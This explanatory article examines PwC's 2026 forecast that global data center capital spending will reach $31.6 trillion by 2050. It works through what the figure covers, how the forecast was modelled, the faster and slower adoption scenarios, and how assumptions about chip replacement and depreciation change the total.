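# PwC's estimate that AI infrastructure will cost $31.6 trillion through 2050

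## What PwC estimated and what the figure counts

On 2 September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm PwC published a forecast that the world will spend $31.6 trillion on data centers between 2026 and 2050. A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need, where companies build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Global Data Centre Outlook 2026–50* uses modelling that PwC commissioned from Oxford Economics, an economic forecasting firm. PwC thinks the total could plausibly be anywhere from about $22 trillion to nearly $50 trillion, depending largely on how fast people and businesses adopt AI.

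Most people will have seen the figure shortened in headlines, such as Fox Business' *AI infrastructure investment projected to top $31T by 2050* or Semafor's *Global AI infrastructure spending could top $31T, PwC estimates* (2026). Others rounded it up, as Tom's Hardware did in *AI data center investment projected to hit $32 trillion by 2050*. The headline of Portfolio Adviser's *PwC* (2026) gives the sum in pounds, which would make it about a third larger, but the article itself uses dollars. Fox Business reported both ends of PwC's range of $22 trillion to $50 trillion, Semafor reported neither, and Bloomberg's story, which the Deccan Chronicle ran in India as *Data Center Spending to Reach $31.6 Trillion by 2050 on AI Boom*, included only the upper end.

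PwC's own press release is headlined *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (2026). But the forecast covers data centers of every kind, including the many that do ordinary cloud computing, meaning storage and processing that customers rent over the internet.

### Data centers and their buyers

The $31.6 trillion covers only capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings and servers. It excludes electricity, wages and other running costs, so the full cost of building, equipping and running all these data centers for 25 years would be higher.

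PwC divides the cost between buildings and structures and information and communications technology (ICT) equipment, its term for the servers, chips, storage and networking inside. Concrete and steel are a small part of what a builder charges for, even though construction costs exclude the computers. According to *Data centre construction cost trends*, a cost guide from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, the shell and architectural work of a typical air-cooled American data center account for 14% of the construction cost. Electrical systems account for 54%, cooling and other mechanical systems for 22%, and the contractor's site costs and fees for the rest. In the liquid-cooled designs that suit AI, the shell's share drops to 9% and the mechanical share rises to 33%.

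Older cloud data centers relied mainly on central processing units (CPUs), which are general-purpose chips. AI needs accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which cost more and use more power than CPUs, and better versions come out sooner. PwC assumes that owners replace their equipment every four to six years, and much of the forecast depends on this assumption.

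PwC writes that hyperscalers, the few companies that run computing at the largest scale, were the dominant buyers in the market for most of the past decade. They are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. AI has brought in other buyers, including neoclouds, which are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the AI systems, and inference platforms, which run finished models for customers. Ordinary enterprises also buy capacity, as do governments that want computing in their own countries.

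According to PwC, these buyers carry different risks. Neoclouds and model developers want dense clusters of GPUs, and they suffer if chips run short or if AI earns less than they hoped. Enterprise demand is steadier, but enterprises have governance requirements and need AI to fit into their existing systems. Governments move only as fast as their procurement processes allow. Hyperscalers are large enough to underwrite big projects, and they most need those projects built quickly.

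Where data centers are built also depends on what the computers are doing. Training builds an AI model by running huge amounts of data through many chips. Inference runs the finished model each time a user asks it a question or gives it a task. Training can happen far from customers, so it tends to go where power is cheap and large sites are available. Inference is more tied to place, because delays matter to users and because banks, hospitals and public agencies may have to keep their data within a country. PwC estimates that about 30% of all data center workloads already have some local requirement of this kind.

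### The headline results

PwC's central scenario puts annual spending at roughly $800 billion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050. The implied growth rate falls sharply, from about 8% a year between 2026 and 2030 to about 2.5% a year over the following two decades. PwC describes this as spending that "accelerates over time", and Semafor also reported that investment was set to accelerate, which is true in the sense that the yearly amount keeps rising.

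What the money buys also changes. Equipment makes up 70% of spending in 2026 and 93% in 2050. Applying those shares to PwC's rounded totals gives approximate dollar amounts:

| | 2026 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Total annual spending | $800 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Equipment share | 70% | 93% |
| Equipment | $560 billion | $1.67 trillion |
| Buildings and structures | $240 billion | $130 billion |

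In this forecast, the world spends roughly half as much on data center buildings in 2050 as it does now, and hardware accounts for the whole increase in spending. The starting point agrees fairly well with a general infrastructure forecast that the same two firms produced a few months earlier. PwC's *Global infrastructure spending to top $150 trillion through 2050* (2026) put spending on data center buildings at $252 billion in 2027. The full version, PwC's *Global Infrastructure Outlook 2025-50*, forecasts that new building will slow in the 2030s and that spending on structures will stay constant in the 2040s. Because Oxford Economics modelled both forecasts, their agreement shows that they are consistent but does little to confirm either.

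Singapore is an example of how spending splits between equipment and construction. *Singapore's next data centre chapter*, by PwC partners Wilkinson and Mason, puts the country's spending in 2026 at about $7 billion, of which $5 billion is for equipment and $2 billion for construction. It projects that by 2050 equipment spending will more than triple to $16.6 billion, while construction spending will rise slightly to about $2.5 billion.

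Slower AI adoption lowers the central estimate by about $10 trillion, to about $22 trillion, and faster adoption raises it by about $18 trillion, to about $50 trillion. PwC calls the central scenario the most likely path under current assumptions about AI adoption, supply chains and policy, and treats the alternatives as coherent departures from it. It assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, so the lower and upper totals are not the bounds of a confidence interval. The central scenario also assumes that chips move fairly freely across borders, and PwC ran separate scenarios in which they do not.

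The Deccan Chronicle compared the total with the annual gross domestic product of the United States, roughly $30 trillion. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets 25 years of worldwide spending against one year of one country's output. Spread evenly, $31.6 trillion is about $1.26 trillion a year, or around 4% of current US output, which is still a very large amount for a single kind of asset.

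### What the total includes and leaves out

The model starts from demand for web and data services in general, so the total includes cloud storage, business software and everything else that runs in a data center. The $31.6 trillion also includes spending in Africa, although PwC says its central scenario there is not a bet on AI, because the region is mostly buying basic digital infrastructure.

The published report does not break out how much of the total is for AI. In outside projections, AI accounts for only part of data center capacity and electricity use. Peck reported in *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn* that the property company JLL expects AI to account for half of all data center capacity by 2030. The International Energy Agency projected in April 2026 that electricity use by all data centers would roughly double between 2025 and 2030, while use by AI data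 centers would triple, according to Fierce Network's *AI boom through 2050 hinges on power supply, politics, PwC says*.

Half of the capacity would probably mean more than half of the spending for AI, because GPUs cost more per megawatt than ordinary computing hardware. AI therefore seems likely to account for most of PwC's total, but its exact share is unknown. The $22 trillion case doesn't isolate the cost of ordinary computing either, because it assumes slower AI adoption rather than none.

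The forecast covers 46 countries and territories, which PwC says make up the vast majority of the world's economic activity, so "global" is also slightly loose. The April infrastructure forecast covered 45, with 88% of world output. If the two lists are similar, the newer forecast leaves out about a tenth of the world economy, though probably a smaller share of its data centers.

The figure's coverage is least clear for electricity. PwC's method note lists "power and cooling systems" under buildings and structures, so the figure clearly includes electrical equipment on the site. Elsewhere PwC lists utility connections as part of a site's core infrastructure, so the figure may also include the connection to the grid. But PwC took its construction costs from Turner & Townsend's index, which excludes utility works, land, site works and professional fees, according to Turner & Townsend's *Methodology*.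 PwC does not say whether it added any of these back.

The total almost certainly excludes power plants and long-distance transmission lines, although PwC never says so directly. The best evidence is the April forecast, which puts them in a separate power sector. That sector covers generation, storage, transmission and distribution, and totals $25 trillion through 2050. Data center buildings fall under digital infrastructure, and PwC described spending on chips and servers as additional to both sectors. The data center forecast is a separate exercise, so its boundaries could differ, but it would be odd for the same firms to move $25 trillion of assets to another heading without saying so. Generators on a data center's own land are harder to classify, because PwC notes that operators increasingly bring their own generation but doesn't say whether it counted the cost.

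These gaps matter most in the early years, when buildings and structures are 30% of spending. By 2050 they are 7%, so even doubling their cost would raise that year's total by only 7%. But if somebody has to build a grid or power station first, the cost could be large, and the $31.6 trillion includes none of it.

All of PwC's amounts are in real US dollars, meaning they are adjusted for inflation. The $1.8 trillion for 2050 is what that year's purchases would cost at 2025 prices. If prices rose by 2% a year, the same purchases would cost nearly $3 trillion in 2050 dollars. Company accounts and most spending plans use ordinary dollars, so anyone comparing them with PwC's figures for later years has to adjust for inflation. This adjustment is different from discounting, in which investors value a future dollar less than one today. PwC did not discount its total, so a dollar spent in 2050 counts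 the same as one spent in 2026.

### PwC's own stake

PwC sells advice to the people who would spend this money, so a forecast of a huge and complicated market suits its business. Its *AI Infrastructure services* web page displays the $31.6 trillion figure and offers help to investors, developers, operators and governments, from choosing sites and raising finance to running the finished business. The report also closes with recommendations for investors, operators and policymakers.

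That is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, but it does not make them wrong, and much of the advice is cautious. PwC warns investors that they often underprice the risk of chips becoming obsolete, and tells governments that ordering grid equipment without credible demand would leave some of it stranded.

PwC is much less cautious about money and demand. It writes in its closing passage that the question "isn't whether the capital exists. It does", and says just as flatly that the demand exists. Data Center Frontier's *PwC Maps $31.6 Trillion AI Data Center Buildout Through 2050*, a trade-press summary, concluded from this that PwC considers megawatts, grid equipment, chips and political permission scarce, but not capital.

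PwC is more guarded earlier in the report. It writes that capital "should be available in sufficient quantities" and that AI revenue has to keep rising for decades to support the spending. If adoption stalls or prices weaken, it says, spending in the later years becomes harder to fund. In its slower-adoption case, very large data centers sit half empty. The report's confident ending is easier to accept for 2026, when buyers are visibly spending, than for the 2040s. PwC publishes no estimate of the AI revenue or borrowing needed to cover the spending.

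## How the forecast was calculated

PwC does not mention AI revenue in its account of its method either. Oxford Economics built the central scenario in three stages. It forecast global demand for computing, divided that computing among countries, and estimated its cost. The stages are linked by IT load, which is the electric power the computers draw, excluding cooling and lighting. PwC measures it in megawatts (MW). A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

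### Demand for digital services

The starting point is that people and businesses use more web and data services as their economies grow. PwC models this demand country by country with a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched letter S. A new service spreads slowly while few people know about it, then quickly, then slowly again once most of those who want it have it. The formula is:

share of people using the service = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (year − midpoint)))

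The ceiling is the share of people who will eventually use the service, the midpoint is the year when half of them do, and e is a constant of about 2.718.

Plenty of products have followed such a curve, so it is a reasonable choice. The trouble is that early data say very little about the ceiling. Take two invented services that both reached 2% of people in 2020 and 6% in 2025:

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
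|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 80% | 2% | 6% | 18% | 62% | 78% |
| Ceiling of 40% | 2% | 6% | 16% | 36% | 40% |

The two services would have been indistinguishable in 2025, and even in 2030 the gap between them would be small enough to blame on bad data. By 2050 one is twice the size of the other. PwC's method note doesn't give the ceilings or speeds behind its own curves, so outsiders can't work out how much of the forecast depends on them.

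PwC then scales each country's demand by its projected economic growth. If the effects of adoption and growth simply multiply, demand rises sixfold in a country where adoption triples and the economy doubles, but only threefold if the economy stagnates.

PwC built its global forecast of IT load from these national forecasts and other sources, such as the International Energy Agency and the Uptime Institute, which surveys and certifies data centers. Converting demand into load requires an assumption about how busy the servers are. Suppose customers need as much computing as 50 MW of servers could provide at full capacity. If servers are busy half the time on average, owners need 100 MW of them. If servers are busy 60% of the time, owners need only 83 MW. PwC bases its long-run utilization assumption on historical data but does not give the figure.

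### Dividing the load among countries

The second stage uses a regression, a statistical method that finds how strongly one thing tends to vary with others. For example, a regression could use electricity price as its only variable. If countries with 10% cheaper power tend to have 5% more data center capacity than their size would predict, the regression gives electricity prices a matching weight, and a country with cheap power gets a larger share of future capacity. A multivariate regression does this for many variables at once, estimating the effect of each while holding the others fixed.

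PwC's version has 11 variables, of which it names six: electricity prices, losses in transmission and distribution, the presence of hyperscale cloud companies, semiconductor trade, exports of ICT services, and cybersecurity maturity. That is a lot for 46 countries and territories, because one observation for each would give only about four per variable. Rich countries also tend to score well on several variables at once, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. Several years of data would help a little, but PwC doesn't say whether it used them.

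The method is also somewhat circular, because hyperscalers attract data centers to a country but are present there partly because they have already built data centers. A regression that includes hyperscaler presence will tend to favor countries that are already ahead.

For the years up to 2030, PwC combines these results with an analysis of the near-term project pipeline. Data centers already under construction are better evidence of capacity in those years than a regression is. If the regression gave a country 1 GW in 2030 but developers had already started building 2 GW, the forecast would presumably be closer to 2 GW. After 2030, the forecast moves gradually to a long-run distribution that extends to 2050.

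PwC expects the United States to account for $15.1 trillion of the spending, or 48% of the world total, and the Americas as a whole for $16.5 trillion. It forecasts $8.2 trillion for Asia-Pacific, $5.6 trillion for Europe, $1.1 trillion for the Middle East and $255 billion for Africa. Asia-Pacific and Europe each account for a smaller share of the spending than of the world economy, in Europe's case because of power shortages, slow planning and rules that differ from country to country.

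Mistakes at this stage should affect the geographic breakdown more than the total, because the global load is calculated in the first stage. They can still change the total somewhat, since a megawatt costs more to build in some places than in others.

### From megawatts to dollars

In the third stage, PwC multiplies the capacity forecasts by building costs from Turner & Townsend's index and by equipment costs from other research. Turner & Townsend put building costs at $9.90 per watt in Atlanta and $15.20 per watt in Tokyo. At those prices, the building for a 100 MW data center would cost about $990 million in Atlanta and $1.52 billion in Tokyo.

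These costs are for ordinary air-cooled cloud data centers. Liquid-cooled ones in the US cost 7–10% more on average. Turner & Townsend warn that there are no extensive global benchmarks for AI sites yet. Their index also draws on projects in "more than 20 countries", so PwC presumably had to estimate costs for some of the 46 places in its forecast.

Equipment matters far more, but PwC cites only "ICT equipment cost research" for it and gives no price. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) offers a rough substitute. It puts the cost of fitting out a site for AI at up to $25 million per MW, compared with a global average of $11.3 million per MW for the building. At those rates, equipping a 100 MW AI data center costs up to $2.5 billion, more than twice as much as building it.

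Owners pay for a building once but replace its equipment every few years. At JLL's prices, a hypothetical region that starts with 1,000 MW, adds 200 MW a year and replaces a fifth of its existing equipment annually would spend $2.3 billion a year on buildings and $10 billion on equipment. Later, with 3,000 MW and only 100 MW added each year, it would spend $1.1 billion on buildings and $17.5 billion on equipment. Construction would have halved, but total spending would have risen by half, and equipment's share of it would have grown from 82% to 94%. PwC's forecast follows much the same pattern.

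### Why faster chips do not lower the total

PwC counts capacity in megawatts rather than computations, so the cost of computing doesn't fall in this forecast even though each generation of chips does more work per watt.

Suppose the owner of a 100 MW data center installs new chips that do four times as much work per watt. The site still has 100 MW of capacity, so under this method the new equipment costs about as much as the old but does four times as much computing. The forecast depends on customers wanting the extra computing, because if they wanted no more than before, 25 MW would be enough and the owner could spend a quarter as much.

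PwC acknowledges that efficient chips reduce the number of servers a given job needs but also make computing cheaper, which leads people to find new uses for it. Economists call the second effect a rebound. PwC relies on economic growth and the spread of digital services to capture both effects, and does not model either one separately.

That in effect assumes the two effects will balance in future roughly as they did in the past. If work per watt doubled every three years, for example, a megawatt would do 256 times as much computing in 2050 as in 2026. Even a flat forecast in megawatts would then require demand for computing to rise 256-fold. Demand has grown enormously before, so such a rise is possible but not guaranteed.

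Some of the work could also move from data centers to smartphones. JLL expects that between about 2032 and 2035, phones might handle complex reasoning that previously needed the cloud.

PwC also assumes "no structural break in chip pricing," meaning no lasting jump or collapse. But it lets the average cost of a megawatt rise as GPUs replace cheaper hardware. JLL puts the price of an AI GPU at $15,000 to $30,000, compared with $1,200 for a traditional CPU.

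A large change in equipment prices could easily outweigh everything else in the model, because equipment accounts for about $1.67 trillion of the $1.8 trillion that PwC forecasts for 2050. If competition among chipmakers halved the price of equipment per megawatt, and buyers did not respond by buying more, the year's total would fall to about $960 billion. If the price rose by half, the total would be about $2.6 trillion. PwC treats fundamentally new kinds of computer, especially quantum computers, as outside the range it modelled.

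### The faster and slower scenarios

The $50 trillion case assumes that AI use in every country follows the historic growth rate of the current leader, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). PwC took the data from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which estimates how many people used a generative AI product during each half of that year. Microsoft starts with anonymized data from its own products and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. A later edition, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), adds another quarter:

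| Share of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |

The UAE's growth rate can be measured in relative terms or in percentage points, and the choice makes a great difference. In relative terms, the number of users rose by about 8% between the two halves of 2025 in both the UAE and the world, so giving everyone the UAE's rate would change almost nothing. In percentage points, the UAE gained 4.6 and the world only 1.2. The world would reach the UAE's 64% in about five years if it gained 4.6 points every half-year, compared with about twenty years at 1.2 points.

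PwC doesn't specify which it used or over what period. Since the scenario adds $18 trillion, it must have used something closer to the second reading, or perhaps a logistic curve fitted to the UAE's longer history. Global adoption has picked up since then, rising 1.5 points in the first quarter of 2026, which is more than in the previous half-year and about two-thirds of the UAE's late-2025 pace.

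The number of users is also a crude measure of how much computing they use. Somebody who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who runs a team of AI agents all day, although the programmer uses vastly more electricity. Once most people have tried AI, nearly all further growth in load must come from heavier use, which a count of users doesn't measure.

PwC's slower case assumes that AI use is shallower than builders are planning for, but PwC doesn't give a figure. Operators first cut their GPU orders, then cut back construction once the surplus becomes visible. This sequence is plausible because a company can cancel or postpone a chip order more easily than it can abandon a half-finished building.

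Faster adoption raises spending in the Americas from $16.5 trillion to $27.1 trillion, the largest increase in dollars. Asia-Pacific has the largest percentage swing, up 69% in the faster case and down 34% in the slower one. Spending in Europe rises only 23% with faster adoption because, according to PwC, supply constraints already limit it in the central scenario.

Nobody can calculate an expected total without probabilities for the three scenarios. The faster scenario is further above the central one than the slower scenario is below it, so weighting all three equally would give about $34.5 trillion. There is no good reason to weight them equally, but the example shows that someone who accepts $31.6 trillion as the most likely outcome could still reasonably expect a higher total on average.

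### Checking the yearly path

The text of PwC's report gives annual spending for only three years: $800 billion for 2026, $1.1 trillion for 2030 and $1.8 trillion for 2050. If spending grew smoothly between those years, it would total $4.7 trillion from 2026 through 2030 and $28.8 trillion from 2031 through 2050, or $33.5 trillion in all. PwC's total is $1.9 trillion lower, so its annual figures must be lower than smooth growth would give in at least some years.

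Neither rounding nor a slow start explains the gap. If the true figures were as low as rounding allows, at $750 billion, $1.05 trillion and $1.75 trillion, smooth growth would still give $32.2 trillion. If spending stayed at $800 billion until 2029 and then jumped to $1.1 trillion, the total would fall by only $0.4 trillion.

Most of the shortfall therefore has to come after 2030. For example, spending could stay at $1.1 trillion until 2036 and then grow by 3.6% a year. Many other paths would fit, but all of them include a period of weak spending after 2030. If that period falls in the 2030s, PwC's statement that spending accelerates over time would describe the 2040s better than the 2030s.

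Another PwC estimate may support this. PwC's *Where to play in the increasingly diverse data centre economy* (July 2026) puts spending at about $5.1 trillion by the end of 2030. If that covers 2026 to 2030, spending in those years is higher than smooth growth would produce, and only $26.5 trillion remains for the following twenty years. But PwC does not give a starting year, and if the total includes 2025, it could be consistent with the $4.7 trillion.

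The forecast looks like a steady long-run trend with a temporary rise around 2030, which adds little to the total. Constant growth of 3.4% a year from 2026 to 2050 would give a total of $30.9 trillion, close to PwC's $31.6 trillion.

### Checking the buildings

The second check starts from the amounts that PwC's equipment shares leave for buildings, $240 billion in 2026 and about $126 billion in 2050.

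The first amount, for 2026, is about a sixth higher than PwC's April infrastructure outlook implies for that year. The April outlook gives $114 billion for 2024 and $252 billion for 2027, both in 2023 dollars. US consumer prices rose about 6% between 2023 and 2025, so the 2027 figure is roughly $266 billion in the 2025 dollars of the September forecast, which puts it further above the first amount. Steady growth from 2024 to 2027 would put the April figure for 2026 at about $205 billion in 2025 dollars.

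The definitions may also differ. PwC counted investment in "fixed, immovable structures" for the April outlook, while the September category explicitly includes power and cooling systems.

The April forecast also implies that spending on data center buildings would fall by more than a third after 2027 if it grew steadily until then. PwC put the total for 2024 to 2032 at just over $1.5 trillion. Steady growth would use about $700 billion of that by the end of 2027, leaving around $160 billion a year for the next five years.

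The US figures fall further. PwC's *The US needs an estimated $33T infrastructure super-cycle* (2026) projects that US spending on data center buildings will rise from $53 billion in 2024 to $118 billion in 2027, but total only about $1.4 trillion by 2050. That leaves an average of less than $50 billion a year after 2027, slightly below the 2024 level. PwC explains that new sites will first have to absorb the growth in demand, and investment will then shift from adding capacity to using existing capacity better.

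At JLL's average cost of $11.3 million per MW, the $240 billion for 2026 would pay for about 21 GW of new data centers, the $252 billion for 2027 for about 22 GW, and the $126 billion for 2050 for about 11 GW.

These conversions are very approximate. JLL's average is for a single-tenant, air-cooled 50 MW building and excludes land and computers. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook*, from another property company, gives $14 million to $16 million per MW for the most demanding builds. At $15 million per MW, the 2026 figure would pay for only 16 GW. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports a wider range from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, of $8.9 million to $23.3 million per MW on new sites in the United States and Canada, excluding chips. Some of the building spending PwC forecasts may also go into upgrading old sites, which adds little or no capacity.

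Costs may also rise faster than inflation. According to the CRE Daily headline, they rose 21% over a period when general inflation was about 5%. If construction costs rose 2% a year faster than inflation until 2050, that year's $126 billion would buy about 7 GW rather than 11 GW. PwC does not say whether it allows for this.

With those caveats, 21 GW is a believable figure for 2026. JLL expected the world to add 12 GW in 2026, 15 GW in 2027 and 20 GW in 2028. A 50 MW data center takes 18 months to build on average, so much of the money spent in 2026 pays for capacity that opens later. The consulting firm BCG, which also measures IT load, forecasts that capacity excluding China will rise by 19 GW in 2026 and 26 GW in 2027.

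More recent evidence makes PwC's figure look low. In August, JLL reported that North America alone had 66 GW under construction (Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record*). Even if that took three years to finish, it would be 22 GW a year, about as much as PwC's projected spending would buy worldwide. Some of those projects may run late or never open, but tenants have already committed to 95% of the capacity.

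The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the computing capacity PwC's forecast implies for 2050. At JLL's upper price of $25 million per MW, $1.67 trillion buys equipment for about 67 GW in a year. If 11 GW of that goes into new buildings and the rest replaces a fifth of the equipment in existing data centers, those data centers have a total capacity of about 280 GW. A lower equipment price would imply more capacity. JLL expects 200 GW as early as 2030, so despite its large total, PwC's forecast could involve fairly modest growth in capacity after that year.

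### What this kind of model can and cannot show

A model like this is useful for projecting what happens if familiar patterns continue. It keeps the parts of the forecast consistent, so a forecast of more servers also includes the buildings to house them and the replacement of old ones. A modeler can also change one assumption and see how the rest of the forecast changes. Existing projects partly support its forecasts for the next few years.

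The forecast for the 2040s is based mainly on the past relationship between economic growth and the use of digital services. Most of the data on that relationship comes from a period when people used computers to store files, watch videos and run business software. AI may follow the same relationship, but there are only a few years of data on it, and AI agents can use computing power without a person operating them. Adding more countries or variables to the regression would not help, because no country has yet experienced what the model is used to predict.

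PwC's forecast also takes economic growth as an input, with higher growth raising demand for data centers. PwC describes scenarios in which people adopt AI at different speeds, but none in which AI changes the growth rate. Some economists think AI could speed up growth a great deal, while others expect a small effect. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in size between 2026 and 2050, while one that grows by 6% quadruples. If demand for computing simply kept pace with the economy, the faster-growing economy would need twice as much as the slower one by 2050, before counting any change in how people use AI.

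## How long AI chips last before they are replaced

PwC's forecast depends on economic growth, which affects demand for equipment, and on how long that equipment lasts. PwC assumes equipment is replaced every four to six years, so a building that lasts 20 years needs three to five rounds of it, counting the first. PwC uses this assumption in every scenario, so its range of totals doesn't reflect uncertainty about how long equipment will last.

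People often mean different things by how long a chip lasts. A chip wears out physically when it fails, or fails too often to be worth repairing. It becomes economically obsolete when it still works but its owner would do better to use the space and power for something newer. Accountants use a chip's useful life, the number of years a company expects to use it, and spread the purchase price over those years as an annual charge called depreciation. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), an analysis for the bank Goldman Sachs, gives the example of a $50,000 accelerator with a useful life of five years, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses.

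PwC is forecasting purchases, so it needs to know when owners actually replace their chips. Most of the public evidence is instead about useful lives, the periods over which companies depreciate chips in their accounts. A chip's useful life can differ from the time until it is replaced, because a company can keep running a chip for years after writing its value down to zero, or scrap it early and have to pay for a new one before the old one is fully depreciated.

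A company can also replace its chips more often than the world as a whole needs to. If Microsoft sold its chips after three years to a smaller cloud company that ran them for another three, Microsoft would buy new chips every three years, but the world would need to replace them only every six.

### Twelve dollars of equipment for each dollar of building

PwC claims that every $1 of construction effectively commits the market to roughly $12 of equipment. It doesn't show the calculation, but its other figures allow a rough check. The 70% equipment share in 2026 works out at $2.33 of equipment per $1 of building. Suppose that is what the first fit-out costs:

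| Years between rounds | Rounds in 20 years | Equipment per $1 of building at constant cost | Yearly rise in equipment cost needed to reach $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | $11.70 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4 | $9.30 | 3% |
| 6 | 3 | $7.00 | 8% |

If chips are replaced every four years, the claim holds almost exactly. If they are replaced every six years, the third round would have to cost about two and a half times as much as the first, after inflation, for the claim to hold. PwC expects equipment to cost more per megawatt over time, so something like the middle row is possible.

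The $2.33 is probably too high a starting point, however, because some of the equipment companies buy in 2026 goes into buildings they already had. Lee and Greenbaum assume $80,500 per GPU, including its share of the server, and 3 kilowatts of power for each. That comes to about $27 million of equipment per MW, compared with $15 million for the building, or $1.80 of equipment per $1 of building. At that ratio, five rounds of equipment would cost $9 per $1 of building, and three rounds would cost $5.40.

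Alphabet's spending is similar. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the company as saying that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was for servers and networking and 35% for data centers, or about $1.86 on servers and networking for every $1 on data centers. According to its filing, republished on edgar.tools (2026), servers and networking made up only about 60% of the technical infrastructure it owned at the end of 2025, although the other 40% includes land.

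A building that lasts longer goes through more rounds of chips. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Replacing the chips every five years would mean five rounds over 25 years, and PwC's $12 would again be about right. But Lee and Greenbaum warn that data centers designed less than two years ago may not have enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips. The owner of a building that falls short would have to pay for an upgrade or fill it with less demanding equipment.

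The $12 also doesn't seem to be the ratio of equipment to buildings across the whole forecast. If spending on buildings fell evenly from $240 billion in 2026 to $126 billion in 2050, it would total about $4.6 trillion, leaving $27 trillion for equipment, or about $6 per $1 spent on buildings. This is a different measure, since it leaves out equipment bought after 2050 and includes equipment for buildings that already exist. For the ratio to reach 12 to 1 within the period, spending on buildings would have to average less than $100 billion a year, which is below PwC's forecast for either 2026 or 2050.

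$12 is possible only if owners replace equipment near the fast end of PwC's range or if equipment keeps getting more expensive. If they replace it every five or six years at constant cost, $7 to $9 is easier to defend.

### How chip life changes the bill

The longer chips last, the more equipment the same annual spending can maintain. PwC's figures imply $1.67 trillion of equipment spending in 2050. Suppose all of it goes to replacing old equipment. If chips last four years, owners replace a quarter of their stock each year, so the stock is worth $6.7 trillion at purchase prices. If chips last six years, it is worth $10 trillion.

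PwC's method runs in the other direction, because its forecast of megawatts fixes the stock and leaves the yearly bill to depend on chip life. The last column below shows the bill for a stock worth $8.35 trillion, which is what $1.67 trillion a year would maintain if chips lasted five years:

| Chip life | Stock that $1.67 trillion a year maintains | Yearly cost of maintaining $8.35 trillion of equipment |
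|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $5.0 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 4 years | $6.7 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 5 years | $8.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 6 years | $10.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 7 years | $11.7 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

PwC doesn't publish how much of the $31.6 trillion is for replacement. If it were $20 trillion with a five-year cycle, a four-year cycle would raise it to $25 trillion and a six-year cycle would lower it to about $17 trillion. The $8 trillion difference between the four-year and six-year cycles, both within PwC's assumed range, is nearly as large as the $10 trillion drop in PwC's total if AI adoption is slower.

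Lee and Greenbaum call the useful life of chips the single most influential variable in how much AI infrastructure will cost. They test lives from three to seven years, but what changes in their table is depreciation, not purchases:

| Assumed chip life | Depreciation in 2026 | Depreciation, 2026–31 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $165 billion | $4.0 trillion |
| 4 years | $124 billion | $3.5 trillion |
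| 5 years | $99 billion | $3.0 trillion |
| 6 years | $82 billion | $2.6 trillion |
| 7 years | $71 billion | $2.2 trillion |

In every row, companies spend the same $5.1 trillion on computing equipment, out of a $7.6 trillion baseline that also covers buildings and power. Lee and Greenbaum took that figure from Wall Street's forecasts of sales by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Because purchases are fixed in advance, companies have more working equipment at the end if chips last longer, whereas in PwC's model they would spend less.

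Lee and Greenbaum also write that replacement cycles could shift investment totals by hundreds of billions of dollars. This is believable, and the effect should be much larger over 25 years, but their table doesn't test the claim. Their six-year period is also too short to show much of the effect, because a chip bought in 2026 that lasts six years doesn't need replacing until 2032.

### The lives companies use in their accounts

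The largest buyers mostly assume useful lives in the upper half of PwC's range. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. Microsoft uses two to six years. It raised its estimate for servers from four years to six in July 2022, citing better software and advances in technology, and has not changed it since, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

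At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the estimated useful life of certain servers and network assets to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate. Meta expected the change to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. It added $2.59 billion to Meta's net income for the year, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

Amazon raised the estimated useful life of its servers from five years to six in January 2024. A year later it cut the estimate for some of them back to five, and at the end of 2025 it was using five to six years, according to its filing on edgar.tools. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* shows that the cut added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025.

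Amazon also decided in late 2024 to retire some equipment early, and took a charge of about $920 million. Behind the Balance Sheet, a newsletter about company accounts, quotes Amazon as blaming both decisions on the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The early retirements were small for a company of Amazon's size, but they are better evidence for PwC's purposes than any change of estimate, because the equipment actually left service.

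All of these figures cover servers in general. An ordinary file server is less likely to become obsolete than an AI server, so a company could correctly assume that its servers last six years on average and still replace its accelerators after four. Amazon's decision to shorten the estimated life of only some of its equipment is consistent with that.

### The argument that real lives are shorter

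Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers in late 2025 of inflating their profits by overstating how long their chips last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Companies now spend so much that his estimate doesn't require an extreme view of chip lifespans. On Lee and Greenbaum's figures for the whole industry, shortening the assumed life from five years to four would add $181 billion of depreciation over the same three years.

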